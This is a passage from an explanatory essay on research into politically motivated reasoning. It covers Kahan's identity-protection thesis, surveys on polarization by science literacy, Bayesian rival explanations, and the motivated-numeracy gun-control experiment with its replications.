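The effect is also close to the limit of what a survey of this size can detect. Each regression has two interaction terms, one for each worldview scale, and only one of the two is distinguishable from zero by itself. Kahan and colleagues therefore test them together. If knowledge made no difference to the effect of worldview, chance would produce a joint result this strong about 4.5% of the time for climate change and 2.3% of the time for nuclear power. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant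 if that figure is below 5%. The gap between left and right also widens with knowledge, and more clearly, when the researchers replace the worldview scales with party and ideology and combine the two risks into one measure, which makes the finding more credible.

The survey can show only an association, because the researchers compared people who already differed in how much they knew. People who enjoy following public affairs may pick up both scientific facts and their own side's opinions, so knowledge and polarization could rise together without either causing the other. Kahan and colleagues favour the identity-protection thesis, but call it their "best provisional understanding" and ask for experiments to test it.

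The paper has no result on guns. Kahan's evidence on gun control comes from a separate experiment.

### Other issues in American surveys

In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked for the same pattern on six issues. They used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large, nationally representative survey of Americans. For each issue, they checked whether the gap between liberals and conservatives, or between members of liberal and fundamentalist religions, was wider among people with more general education, more science courses or higher science literacy. Because they ran many tests, they discussed only results that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

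| Issue | People analysed | Political gap wider with more | Religious gap wider with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Education, science courses, science literacy | Education, science literacy |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Education, science courses | Education, science courses |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Education, science courses, science literacy | Education, science courses |
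| Climate change | 141 | Science courses, science literacy | None |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | None | None |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | None | None |

Genetically modified food is perhaps the most informative row. People argue about it, and many refuse to eat it, but neither politics nor religion predicted who would, even among more educated people. Fundamentalists were more doubtful about nanotechnology than religious liberals, but this gap was no wider among the more educated. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that religious groups had not publicized their views on nanotechnology widely enough for most members to know them.

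The climate result adds little to the 2012 survey because it comes from only 141 people. The evidence on evolution, the Big Bang and stem cells is much better, and it extends the pattern to religion, which Kahan's worldview scales do not measure. In a statement from Carnegie Mellon University, Fischhoff called the findings "troubling correlations" and said that he and Drummond could only speculate about the causes.

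These six issues include several of the most famous disputes about science in America. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres argue that researchers have generalized from too few such cases. They asked two samples of Americans about 17 topics that people in a pilot study thought politically divisive, including vaccines, homeopathy and the heritability of IQ. Republicans and Democrats held similar views on most of them.

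The researchers then correlated each belief with "cognitive sophistication", a combined measure of how readily people check their first answers, how open they are to contrary evidence and how well they resist impressive-sounding nonsense. In the table, a positive correlation means that more sophisticated people were more likely to take what the researchers regarded as the scientific position.

| Topic | Democrats, sample 1 | Republicans, sample 1 | Democrats, sample 2 | Republicans, sample 2 |
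|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| The Big Bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Safety of nuclear power | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safety of vaccines | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

In the first sample, greater sophistication was not clearly associated with opposing views between the parties on any topic. In the second, it was for global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. The second sample was also messier, because nearly half its members failed at least one attention check and the researchers kept them in, though they found very similar correlations among people who passed. On vaccines and genetically modified food, more sophisticated members of both parties were closer to the scientific view. Across all topics, parties and samples, greater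 sophistication was associated with more agreement with the scientific position in 40 of 68 comparisons and with less in 6.

Pennycook and colleagues conclude that there is only weak evidence for identity-protective reasoning, but their test is stricter than Kahan's. They require opposite trends in the two parties, whereas Kahan and colleagues require only a widening gap. The 2012 nuclear result would have counted against Kahan from the start under the stricter test, because concern fell in both groups. The new data give him more support under the looser test, since the relation between sophistication and belief differed by party on 12 of the 17 topics.

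Both standards are defensible. People who hope that education will produce agreement care whether the gap widens, while people choosing whom to trust care whether one side moves away from the evidence. A group can be more accurate on average and also more divided. *Understanding factual belief polarization* (2022) makes a similar distinction, citing research that found highly educated citizens less likely than others to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, even though their views on it are the most closely tied to ideology.

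### Other countries

Most of this research is American, and the most striking part of the result seems to be specific to the United States. In 2020, Gabriela Czarnek, Małgorzata Kossowska and Paulina Szwed examined how education relates to beliefs about climate change on the left and right in *Education, political ideology, and climate change beliefs around the world*. They compared countries by the human development index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In the great majority of countries, more educated people were more likely to accept that humans are changing the climate. In highly developed countries, this was true on both the left and the right, but the relation was weaker on the right.

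That is still a widening gap like the one in the nuclear result, because both sides move in the same direction but one moves more slowly. The researchers rarely found that more education went with less belief among people on the right. PsyPost's *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker* (2020) notes that this happened in only a few highly developed countries, including the United States. Kossowska told Science in Poland's *Education and political views* that in Poland in 2016, education affected beliefs about climate and politics mattered little.

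Later studies also find weaker divisions abroad. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (2024) covers 60 countries. Belief in climate change averaged 80.7 among the more liberal half of participants and 74.2 among the more conservative half. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for education, but this does not show whether education widens it. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* (2025) tested for such an effect on trust among 10,641 people in 26 countries. People on the right trusted climate scientists less, and the difference was larger among the more educated, but the researchers describe the extra effect as small and uncertain. According to Columbia Public Health's *Global study finds trust climate scientists split across political spectrum*, the link between ideology and distrust was strongest in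 wealthy, democratic countries with high emissions.

Savadori, Dickson and colleagues (2022), in *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, closely followed the design of the 2012 survey but asked about immigration. They gave 551 residents of Trento, in northern Italy, Kahan's twelve worldview statements and short tests of numeracy, economics and science. On a five-point scale of attitudes to immigration, the gap between egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists grew from about 0.5 at one standard deviation below average numeracy to about 0.8 at one above.

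Savadori and colleagues' regression shows egalitarian communitarians becoming more favourable to immigration as their scores rise, while hierarchical individualists hardly change. Their summary, that both groups become more extreme, overstates this result. The Italian data support a widening gap on a question outside natural science, but give no sign that knowledge makes hierarchical individualists more hostile to immigration. Because attitudes to immigration depend heavily on values, a wider gap need not mean that anyone has the facts wrong.

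Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, found that politicians in eight countries were more divided by ideology than ordinary citizens over whether humans are changing the climate. Politicians probably know more about policy than most voters, but they also depend on a party for their jobs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of party loyalty.

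### Believing something and knowing what scientists hold

All these surveys treat people's answers as a record of what they believe. Kahan questioned this in a 2015 paper on the "measurement problem". He argues that people reason both to learn what science has discovered and to express who they are, and that a badly worded question mixes the two.

His clearest example is evolution. He gave about 2,000 Americans an 18-question test of science comprehension, which included a standard true-or-false item on whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average comprehension, a relatively non-religious person had about an 80% chance of answering "true", and a relatively religious person about a 30% chance. Religious people who did better on the rest of the test were no more likely to get the item right, as they should have been if it measured understanding.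 A religious person in the top 1% for science comprehension, who could probably solve the breast cancer problem that almost everyone gets wrong, had only about a 23% chance of answering "true".

When the same statement begins with the words "According to the theory of evolution", religious and non-religious people with equal comprehension do about equally well. This suggests that many of the religious respondents who reject the original statement know what the theory holds but decline to endorse it as their own belief.

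Kahan reports a similar result for climate change. He built a separate test of what people know about climate science and found that Americans with opposed cultural outlooks disagree very little about what climate scientists have concluded, but give different answers when asked what they themselves believe.

This is hard to reconcile with Kahan's own 2011 survey, in which people with opposed worldviews disagreed about what most scientists think. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Politicians and campaigners have argued for years over whether scientists agree about global warming, so people may be more likely to take sides when asked about scientific agreement than when asked about a particular finding.

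This distinction changes what the 2012 survey can show. Respondents rated how much risk they themselves thought climate change posed, so the question resembles the original evolution item rather than the reworded one. A hierarchical individualist who does very well on the science quiz and rates the risk at 2 may be able to explain accurately why climate scientists are worried. Her rating shows that she does not share their concern, or does not wish to say that she does, but it does not show that she has misunderstood them. Drummond and Fischhoff acknowledge the same weakness in their own data, because the General Social Survey's questions on evolution and the Big Bang did not let people separate what scientists believe from their own beliefs.

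It also gives reason to doubt that better teaching will settle such disputes. Kahan cites classroom research which found that students who reject evolution can learn how natural selection works as well as other students, and that those who reason best learn it best. But afterwards, the students who reject evolution are no more likely to say they believe in it.

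## Identity-protective reasoning and the rival explanations

Kahan explains why good teaching does not change these beliefs by pointing to incentives like those of the refinery worker in Oklahoma City. Some steps of his argument have much better support than others.

### The incentive argument

Kahan and colleagues set out the argument in their 2017 paper on gun control. In outline, it has five steps:

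1. One person's belief about climate change alters neither the climate nor climate policy.
2. The same belief can cost her friends or work if her group treats it as a sign of disloyalty.
3. It therefore pays her to weigh the evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with the group.
4. People who reason well are better at this.
5. When everyone does it, the public cannot agree on the evidence, and everyone is worse off.

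Invented figures show how lopsided the incentive is. Suppose a mistaken climate policy would cost every citizen $10,000, and the chance that one voter's belief tips the decision is one in ten million. Her own mistake costs her, on average, $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. Suppose also that disagreeing with her group brings a 5% chance of losing a friendship or business contact worth $2,000 to her. That is an average loss of $100, or 100,000 times as much. If she cares only about her own losses, she should side with the group. But if everyone does the same and a mistaken policy results, each person loses $10,000 to avoid an average loss of $100.

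Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the story of a shared pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while the damage to the grass falls on everyone, so the herders keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Even a herder who sees the problem cannot solve it alone, because one cow fewer will not save the grass. Voters may be in a worse position, because the herders know how many cows they own and could agree on a limit, whereas on Kahan's account people do not notice that they are distorting the evidence.

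Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, concludes that this kind of reasoning shows too much rationality, not too little. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* that being rational only when it helps one's cause is still too little rationality. The two use "rationality" differently. A belief about the climate can serve a sensible aim, such as keeping a friend, and still be unreasonable, because that aim is not evidence about the climate.

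### Do the premises hold?

The argument assumes that hardly any citizen can affect the climate alone, which is true, but also that she ignores other people's losses. In a country of 300 million, the mistaken policy in the example costs $3 trillion in total, and a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing that is worth $300,000. A voter who values a stranger's dollar more than 1/3,000 as much as her own has a stronger reason to get the facts right than to please her friends. Few people make this calculation, so it weakens the claim that bending the evidence is rational more than the claim that people do it.

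Some disputed beliefs are also dangerous to the person who holds them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, give the example of doubts about Covid vaccines, which became a mark of membership in some conservative American groups even though acting on them could be fatal. People may well have been protecting their identities, but it is hard to argue that doing so was in their interest.

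The premise that dissent brings social penalties is the least tested. Kahan and colleagues write of lost trust, stigma and lost economic opportunities, but they do not measure how often these occur. The penalties presumably depend on whom a person knows. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan says that few people define themselves by an ideological group, and that political outlook is only a rough guide to the values of the people they have ties with. If so, a conservative whose colleagues are mostly liberal has a different incentive from a conservative at an oil refinery, and her beliefs about the climate should lean towards her colleagues'. A survey that records only party or worldview cannot test this. Even a survey of people's friends would leave some doubt, since she would also hear more of her colleagues' evidence, which could change her beliefs without any social pressure.

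Even if a belief would benefit people, they may be unable to adopt it for that reason. An offer of a thousand dollars could not make anyone believe that the moon is made of cheese. The philosophical paper *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) raises this difficulty for theories on which people believe things in order to belong. Kahan avoids it by holding that the process is unconscious. In his account, the wish to agree with the group affects how much weight people give the evidence, while they feel that they are judging it on its merits.

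Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found signs that a motive can work in this way. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposition, and told some of them their side only after they had read about the proposition. In that group, people assigned to argue for it were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among people who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone ended up with the same kinds of information, so knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how people read it. However, the motive in this study was to make a case, not to stay on good terms with a group.

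Kahan and colleagues accept that people need only ordinary social competence to find out what their friends think, so those with little numeracy should be able to agree with their group as easily as anyone else. On their account, more skilled people can also defend the group's position in ways that most of their peers could not follow. In a post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website about the 2012 survey, Kahan quotes Kahneman's remark that often "system 2 is just the spokesperson for system 1", meaning that slow thinking often defends a conclusion that fast thinking has already reached.

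The last step, from individual choices to common harm, depends on how a country makes policy. Polarized beliefs do less damage where officials follow scientific advice regardless of what voters think.

### Four similar processes

Several processes besides identity protection can lead people to agree with their own side. The simplest is ignorance, which a good explanation should correct. Someone protecting an identity may fully understand the explanation but still give it little weight.

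Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, is harder to distinguish from identity protection. Confirmation bias can occur without a group, as when a mechanic who is sure that the battery is at fault overlooks a broken cable. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that researchers often confuse the two because group loyalty produces both the old belief and the dismissal of new evidence. He proposes separating them by changing what the evidence means for the group without changing people's prior beliefs.

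In 2015, Kahan and his collaborators had people read about geoengineering, a technological remedy for global warming that would make limits on emissions unnecessary. People who favoured free markets then rated the evidence for warming as much stronger. People suspicious of markets found the evidence less convincing than after reading about the need for stricter emission limits. Confirmation bias predicts neither change, but at least the first has an innocent explanation. Someone who suspects scientists of exaggerating the danger to justify regulation has less reason for suspicion when the remedy involves no regulation.

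People may also adopt their party leaders' opinions without weighing any evidence. *How Partisanship Can Moderate* cites research on voters whose opinion on an issue no longer matched their party's, in which 53% changed their opinion to suit the party and 28% changed party. But leaders' influence has limits. In another experiment it cites, supporters of Donald Trump and Joe Biden moved towards a persuasive message by about as much when they knew that their own leader opposed it. The nanotechnology experiment also shows that groups can divide without guidance from a leader.

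Finally, people may say what their side says without believing it, which is called expressive answering. Researchers showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Trump and Barack Obama. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the Trump photograph showed more people, although it obviously did not. They were probably showing support for Trump rather than reporting what they saw. In another experiment, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by at least 60%.

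Kahan replies that the paid answers are the artificial ones. Nobody pays voters to be right about gun laws, so he thinks unpaid answers better represent the beliefs that guide people as citizens. This is the less convincing of his two arguments, because a person who abandons an opinion for a small sum probably did not hold it very firmly, even if she expresses it whenever politics comes up. He also makes the good point that online workers who earn pennies may just guess which answer the researchers will count as correct, so a paid answer could reflect either a hidden belief or a guess.

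### How people can diverge without any motive

The most serious rival to Kahan's explanation is that people update correctly, but from different prior beliefs or with different trust in their sources. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update. It is simplest in odds, where a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

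Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a chemical is dangerous, and they read the same report saying it is. Ana thinks the source is right 80% of the time, whether or not the chemical is dangerous, while Ben thinks it is right 40% of the time.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Belief after the report | 80% | 40% |
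| Belief after moving only half as far | 67% | 45% |

The last row describes less skilled readers who trust the source as Ana and Ben do but learn less from the report. They move half as far in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as using the square root of the likelihood ratio. Ana's counterpart uses a ratio of 2 and ends at 67%, and Ben's uses 0.82 and ends at 45%. The skilled readers end 40 percentage points apart and the less skilled readers 22, although nobody in the example wants to reach a particular conclusion.

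Ben's distrust is extreme, because he thinks the source is wrong more often than right. A more ordinary sceptic would assume that the source warns of danger whatever the facts, so the warning would give him no information and he would stay at 50%. The gap would still widen with skill, from 17 points to 30.

The assumption that less skilled people adjust their beliefs too little has some support. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, asked about 500 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. Participants then got a hint, "true" or "false", that was right two thirds of the time. Someone who starts at 60% and gets the hint "true" should move to 75%. People who did well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of trick problems, came closer to the correct figure and showed little sign of favouring their own party more than less reflective participants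 did. But the less reflective participants did not always adjust too little, so the halving in the example is a simplification.

Differences in what people already know can have the same effect. Kahan himself gives an example in which three Democrats and three Republicans see a study of human-caused warming. All six agree that its results are three times more probable if humans are causing the warming than if they are not, but two of the Republicans have already read the study and taken it into account. The Democrats' average belief rises from 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' stays at about 26%. The gap grows from 38 points to 55 even though nobody has treated the evidence unfairly.

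### Trusting one's own side in order to be right

In real disputes, people tend to trust sources who share their politics. Kahan treats this as identity protection, but *How Partisanship Can Moderate* explains it as a search for accuracy. People who want the truth look for a source that is competent and means them well. Members of their own group share more of their interests, so they have less reason to mislead them. They also share their values, which matters when the question is partly about values. Suppose a voter who wants universal healthcare cannot assess a detailed plan to pay for medicines. She can reasonably expect an expert with the same aims to recommend a plan she would choose if she understood it.

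On this account, people have most reason to distrust the other side when an issue is most divisive, because that is when opponents gain most by misleading them. Distrust that looks tribal could therefore be ordinary caution. The paper also cites evidence of a pattern that blind loyalty would not produce: people seldom believe implausible headlines, even from their own side, and readily believe plausible ones from sources they distrust.

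The account works better for healthcare plans than for global temperature. A shared belief in free markets does not make someone competent in atmospheric physics, so trust on that question has to rest mainly on the person's good intentions, but politicians often mislead their own supporters. The paper accepts that people sometimes trust their own side too far, and treats this as an honest mistake. That may be right, but Kahan's explanation also predicts mistakes that so regularly favour one's own group.

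### Why most experiments cannot separate motive from prior belief

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two standard experiments on this subject often cannot show that a political motive is at work, because both change more than the motive. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, so some people get a congenial result and others an uncongenial one. In the other, they keep the information the same but switch the party that endorses it.

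In a 2013 experiment, Kahan told participants that the cognitive reflection test measures open-mindedness. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that sceptics do. Participants thought better of the test when their own side was said to do well on it, and this tendency was strongest among those who had scored highest. But a liberal who already believes that climate sceptics ignore evidence has a reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which they excel. That result both threatens her group and contradicts her prior belief, so the experiment cannot show whether she is protecting her identity or reasoning from what she already believed.

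Prior beliefs can also reasonably change how people judge an expert. Suppose readers think an unknown expert is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right half the time. She warns of a danger. By Bayes' rule, a reader who had put the danger at 10% should now think there is a 26% chance that she is good. A reader who had put it at 90% should think the chance is 62%. The same reasoning could explain the pattern in the experiment with the book authors, even if the participants had no wish to protect a group.

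Kahan objects that people who judge evidence by whether it fits their beliefs will never correct a mistake. That is true of people who dismiss unwelcome evidence entirely, but the doubtful reader in this example still raises their estimate of the danger from 10% to 21%. Similarly, in a 1987 study that Tappin and colleagues describe, women who drank a lot of coffee were unusually critical of research linking coffee to a disease, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A low opinion of the evidence is therefore a weak sign that someone has refused to learn from it.

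Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs by measuring those beliefs and adjusting for them statistically. Across three studies, political identity still affected how people judged the evidence, which supports the first half of Kahan's explanation. But they found no sign that this effect grew with skill, which counts against the second half. The effect of prior beliefs did grow with skill, fairly consistently.

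Adjusting for prior beliefs does not conclusively separate their influence from that of identity. If a questionnaire measures prior beliefs imprecisely, some of their influence will look like an effect of identity. Prior beliefs may also result from years of identity-protective reasoning, in which case adjusting for them removes part of what Kahan wants to explain.

Kahan's 2016 essays anticipate part of the criticism. He recommends classifying people by group rather than by their opinion on the issue, and using questions on which they have no opinion yet. In one such experiment, everyone watched the same film of a protest, but some thought the protesters opposed abortion and others thought they were campaigning for gay rights. Viewers with opposed worldviews disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by, and people with the same worldview saw different things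 depending on the cause. The viewers had no prior beliefs about these particular protesters, but they may have had beliefs about how such protesters usually behave, so the design reduces the problem without eliminating it.

A 2024 experiment by Michael Thaler, which Little and Nunnari describe, deals with it more neatly. Thaler asked people for an estimate they thought was as likely to be too high as too low, then gave them a message saying that the true figure was higher, or lower. Because they thought both equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about whether its source was reliable. They still tended to trust messages that supported the answer they preferred, which is good evidence that motives affect judgment.

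Little and Nunnari tested for reasoning motivated by party loyalty by varying whether people learned which party supported a ballot proposition before or after reading the arguments. The order should not matter to a rational reader, and it made no detectable difference. But the propositions they chose had supporters in both parties, so people's opinions on them were unlikely to signal party membership. The result therefore does little to refute Kahan.

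### Motivation to reason and motivated reasoning

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's objection would stand even if bias did grow with skill. It concerns motivated numeracy, Kahan's claim that numerate people use their skill selectively. In his gun-control experiment, participants read a table of figures that seems at first glance to support the wrong answer, and they need some arithmetic to find the right one. Kahan and colleagues suppose that people check the figures only when the first impression is unwelcome, so numerate people get the right answer in that case but accept the wrong one when it is welcome.

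Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that under this explanation nobody gives evidence the wrong weight, which is how Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning. People who feel threatened calculate correctly and the others don't calculate at all, so the motive affects whether people reason, but not how. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people do the arithmetic when the same table is about a skin cream, which doesn't threaten them, so a lack of threat cannot be why they skip it when the topic is guns. They may skip it because they are afraid of what they would find.

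The objection succeeds against Kahan's definition, but it matters less for the broader idea of motivated reasoning. An accountant who rechecks only the bills that look too high may do every sum correctly and still produce books that favour the firm. If a person chooses which claims to check because she wants a certain answer, her reasoning is motivated in the ordinary sense. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's more damaging point is that numerate people may also be better informed and so have stronger reasons for their prior beliefs. They would then resist contrary evidence more than others do, even if they had no wish to reach a particular answer.

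### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Gap between groups as skill rises | Where the gap should appear | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science comprehension thesis | Narrows | Any difficult question | Better teaching |
| Identity-protection thesis | Persists or widens | Questions where an opinion signals membership | Changing what the opinion signals |
| Different prior beliefs or trust | Often widens | Any question where people start from different beliefs or sources | Evidence from a source both sides trust |
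| Confirmation bias | Widens if skill helps people defend old beliefs | Any question on which people have firm opinions | Evidence that arrives before opinions form |
| Following party leaders | Widens if skilled people follow politics more closely | Questions on which leaders disagree | Agreement among leaders |
| Expressive answering | No clear prediction | Politically coded survey questions | Payment for correct answers |

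Most of these explanations are consistent with a gap that widens with skill, so the 2012 survey counts against the science comprehension thesis but does not show which of the others is right. A sharper test would compare people from opposed groups who have the same prior beliefs and the same trust in the source. If only beliefs and trust matter, they should respond to new evidence in the same way. The identity-protection thesis predicts that they will respond differently, and motivated numeracy predicts the largest difference among the most numerate.

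## The gun-control experiment and its replications

In 2013 Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids one weakness of the climate survey, which asked people what they already believed. They showed people with opposed politics the same new figures on gun control and checked who read them correctly. The results, published in 2017, are the main evidence for Kahan's claim of motivated numeracy.

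The first part of that claim is that people read figures more accurately when the result supports what their political side believes. The second is that this bias is stronger among people who are better with numbers. Most later experiments confirm the first part, but in most of them skill does not make the bias any worse.

### A table that misleads

Each participant read about an invented study and saw its results as four numbers in a table. In one version, researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients used it and others did not, and after two weeks the researchers counted how many in each group had got better and how many had got worse.

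| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who did not, or more likely to get worse.

At first glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number. But the two groups differ in size, so the right method is to compare proportions. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, work out the answer:

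- With the cream, 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 74.8% got better.
- Without the cream, 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 83.6% got better.

Patients did better without the cream. About five recovered for each one who got worse, compared with about three among patients who used it.

Earlier research had shown that most people use one of two shortcuts on such problems. Some look only at the top row, see that 223 is more than 75, and conclude that the cream works. They ignore how many patients would have recovered anyway. Others look only at the left column and see that 223 is more than 107. They ignore that more than twice as many patients used the cream as did not. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

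Participants only had to say which group did better in the study, and that question has a definite answer. A statistician might still hesitate to conclude from these figures that the cream does harm, because chance would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time even if the cream had no effect.

The experiment had four versions, all with the same four numbers. Two were about the cream, and swapping the column headings between them reversed the right answer. In the other two, a city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban, and counted how many in each group had a fall or rise in crime over the next year.

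| Version | What the left column counts | First impression | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | Patients who got better | Cream helps | Cream does harm |
| Skin cream, headings swapped | Patients who got worse | Cream does harm | Cream helps |
| Gun ban | Cities where crime fell | Ban cuts crime | Ban raises crime |
| Gun ban, headings swapped | Cities where crime rose | Ban raises crime | Ban cuts crime |

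Swapping the headings separates skill from preference. If liberals did better than conservatives on a single gun table, they might just be better at arithmetic. With two opposite tables, each side gets one where the right answer fits its views and one where it doesn't. The skin-cream version shows how well the same kinds of people do when neither side cares about the answer.

### The original results

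The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults, and each saw one randomly assigned version. The researchers combined party allegiance and ideology into a single political scale. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, including three trick questions like the one about the bat and ball. Participants solved an average of 3.7 of the nine problems.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance, because the shortcuts led to that answer. Even in the more numerate half of the sample, only 48% read the skin-cream table correctly. Among participants who had solved seven or more of the numeracy problems, roughly the top tenth, 75% read it correctly. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on the skin-cream problem.

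On the gun ban, only 57% of that top tenth answered correctly. To show where the errors occurred, the next table uses Kahan and colleagues' published regression coefficients to estimate the share of correct answers among people one standard deviation to the left or right of the political average. "Low numeracy" means three problems solved and "high numeracy" means seven.

| Estimated share answering correctly | Low numeracy | High numeracy |
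|---|---|---|
| *Figures show that the ban cuts crime* | | |
| Liberal Democrats (congenial) | 40% | 72% |
| Conservative Republicans (uncongenial) | 19% | 20% |
| *Figures show that the ban raises crime* | | |
| Conservative Republicans (congenial) | 63% | 86% |
| Liberal Democrats (uncongenial) | 35% | 46% |

Numeracy helped partisans a great deal when the right answer was congenial to their politics, and much less when it was not. Averaging over the two gun tables, Kahan and colleagues estimated that low-numeracy partisans were 25 percentage points (±10) more likely to answer correctly if the right answer was congenial. At high numeracy the gap was 45 points (±14), an increase of 20 points (±16).

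This fits their explanation that numerate people check a first impression only when they dislike it. They also argue that reading the table affected participants' answers. If participants had ignored the figures and picked their side's answer, less numerate partisans would have done as well as numerate ones whenever the right answer suited their politics, but they did far worse.

The experiment is strong evidence of a partisan gap, but much weaker evidence that the gap grows with numeracy. The margin of error is 16 points, so the true growth could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The estimate for high numeracy also relies on few people. A tenth of the sample is about 110 participants, about half of whom saw a gun table. Splitting them by table and political side leaves around 14 people in each group. The regression also uses the other participants' answers, but only by assuming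 that accuracy changes smoothly with numeracy.

To the researchers' surprise, a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the figures showed that the ban raised crime than when they showed that it cut crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected a gun ban to fail. That explanation is sensible, but it means that prior beliefs affected how people read the table, so they could also account for some of the partisan gap.

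### The first failed replication and Kahan's reply

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) were the first to report a failure to replicate, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. They gave students several such tables each. The students were biased towards what they believed, but the more numerate ones were no more biased than the rest. When participants had to weigh competing interpretations before answering, numerate ones were more likely than others to choose a correct answer they disliked.

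The psychologist Mark Brandt criticized the study on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project. The study began with 66 students, some of whom the researchers later excluded, and about 1% were conservative, which is one student. Giving each student several tables helps researchers compare one table with another, but it helps much less with comparing more and less numerate people, or the left and the right, because those comparisons depend on the number of participants.

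The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If Kahan and colleagues had run their design with 66 people instead of 1,111, the margin around their 20-point result would have grown from about 16 points either way to about 66 (16 × √(1,111 ÷ 66)). A sample that small could by chance have shown no effect, or even an effect in the opposite direction.

*Failure of failure to replicate*, a 2018 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reproduces the emails that followed. Sloman at first agreed that he and Ballarini had not failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's. When Kahan asked them to correct the published paper, Sloman refused, writing that they had expected Kahan's pattern but found the opposite. The post sides with Kahan.

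A reader of the post illustrated the issue with a classroom problem. A researcher compares two groups, 60 people in all, and finds a difference that chance would produce only 3% of the time. A colleague repeats the study with 20 people, gets a result that chance would produce 25% of the time, and announces a failure to replicate. The groups differ by almost the same amount in both studies, a little under 0.6 standard deviations, but the second study is too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

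Kahan and Ellen Peters, a psychologist who had worked on the original experiment, made the same complaint in a 2017 paper listed by the Cultural Cognition Project. They objected mainly that the student study had too little statistical power, meaning it was too unlikely to detect a real effect. They also repeated the experiment themselves and found the effect again. Connor and colleagues report that this replication had 1,596 participants from varied backgrounds, but add that a successful replication by another laboratory would be more persuasive.

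Kahan and Peters's objection to the student study is right, but it shows only that one failed replication was uninformative. It also commits them to taking a large study of ordinary Americans seriously.

### A test that meets the objection

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand ran such a study in January 2022 and reported it in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). Their 2,355 participants came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits American adults by random selection. Before they began, they consulted one of the original authors, who agreed that the panel was representative enough. They also preregistered the study, publicly recording their plans before seeing the results so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit what they found.

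Each participant answered nine numeracy questions and then read a table about one of five disputes: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The table used the same four numbers as the original experiment, and the researchers again randomly varied which answer was right.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer was congenial. More numerate participants were also more accurate, but numeracy helped almost equally with congenial results (coefficient 0.111) and uncongenial ones (0.110). If Kahan was right, the interaction between numeracy and congeniality should have been clearly positive, but it was 0.002. If numeracy had no influence on the bias, chance would produce an interaction at least that far from zero 94% of the time.

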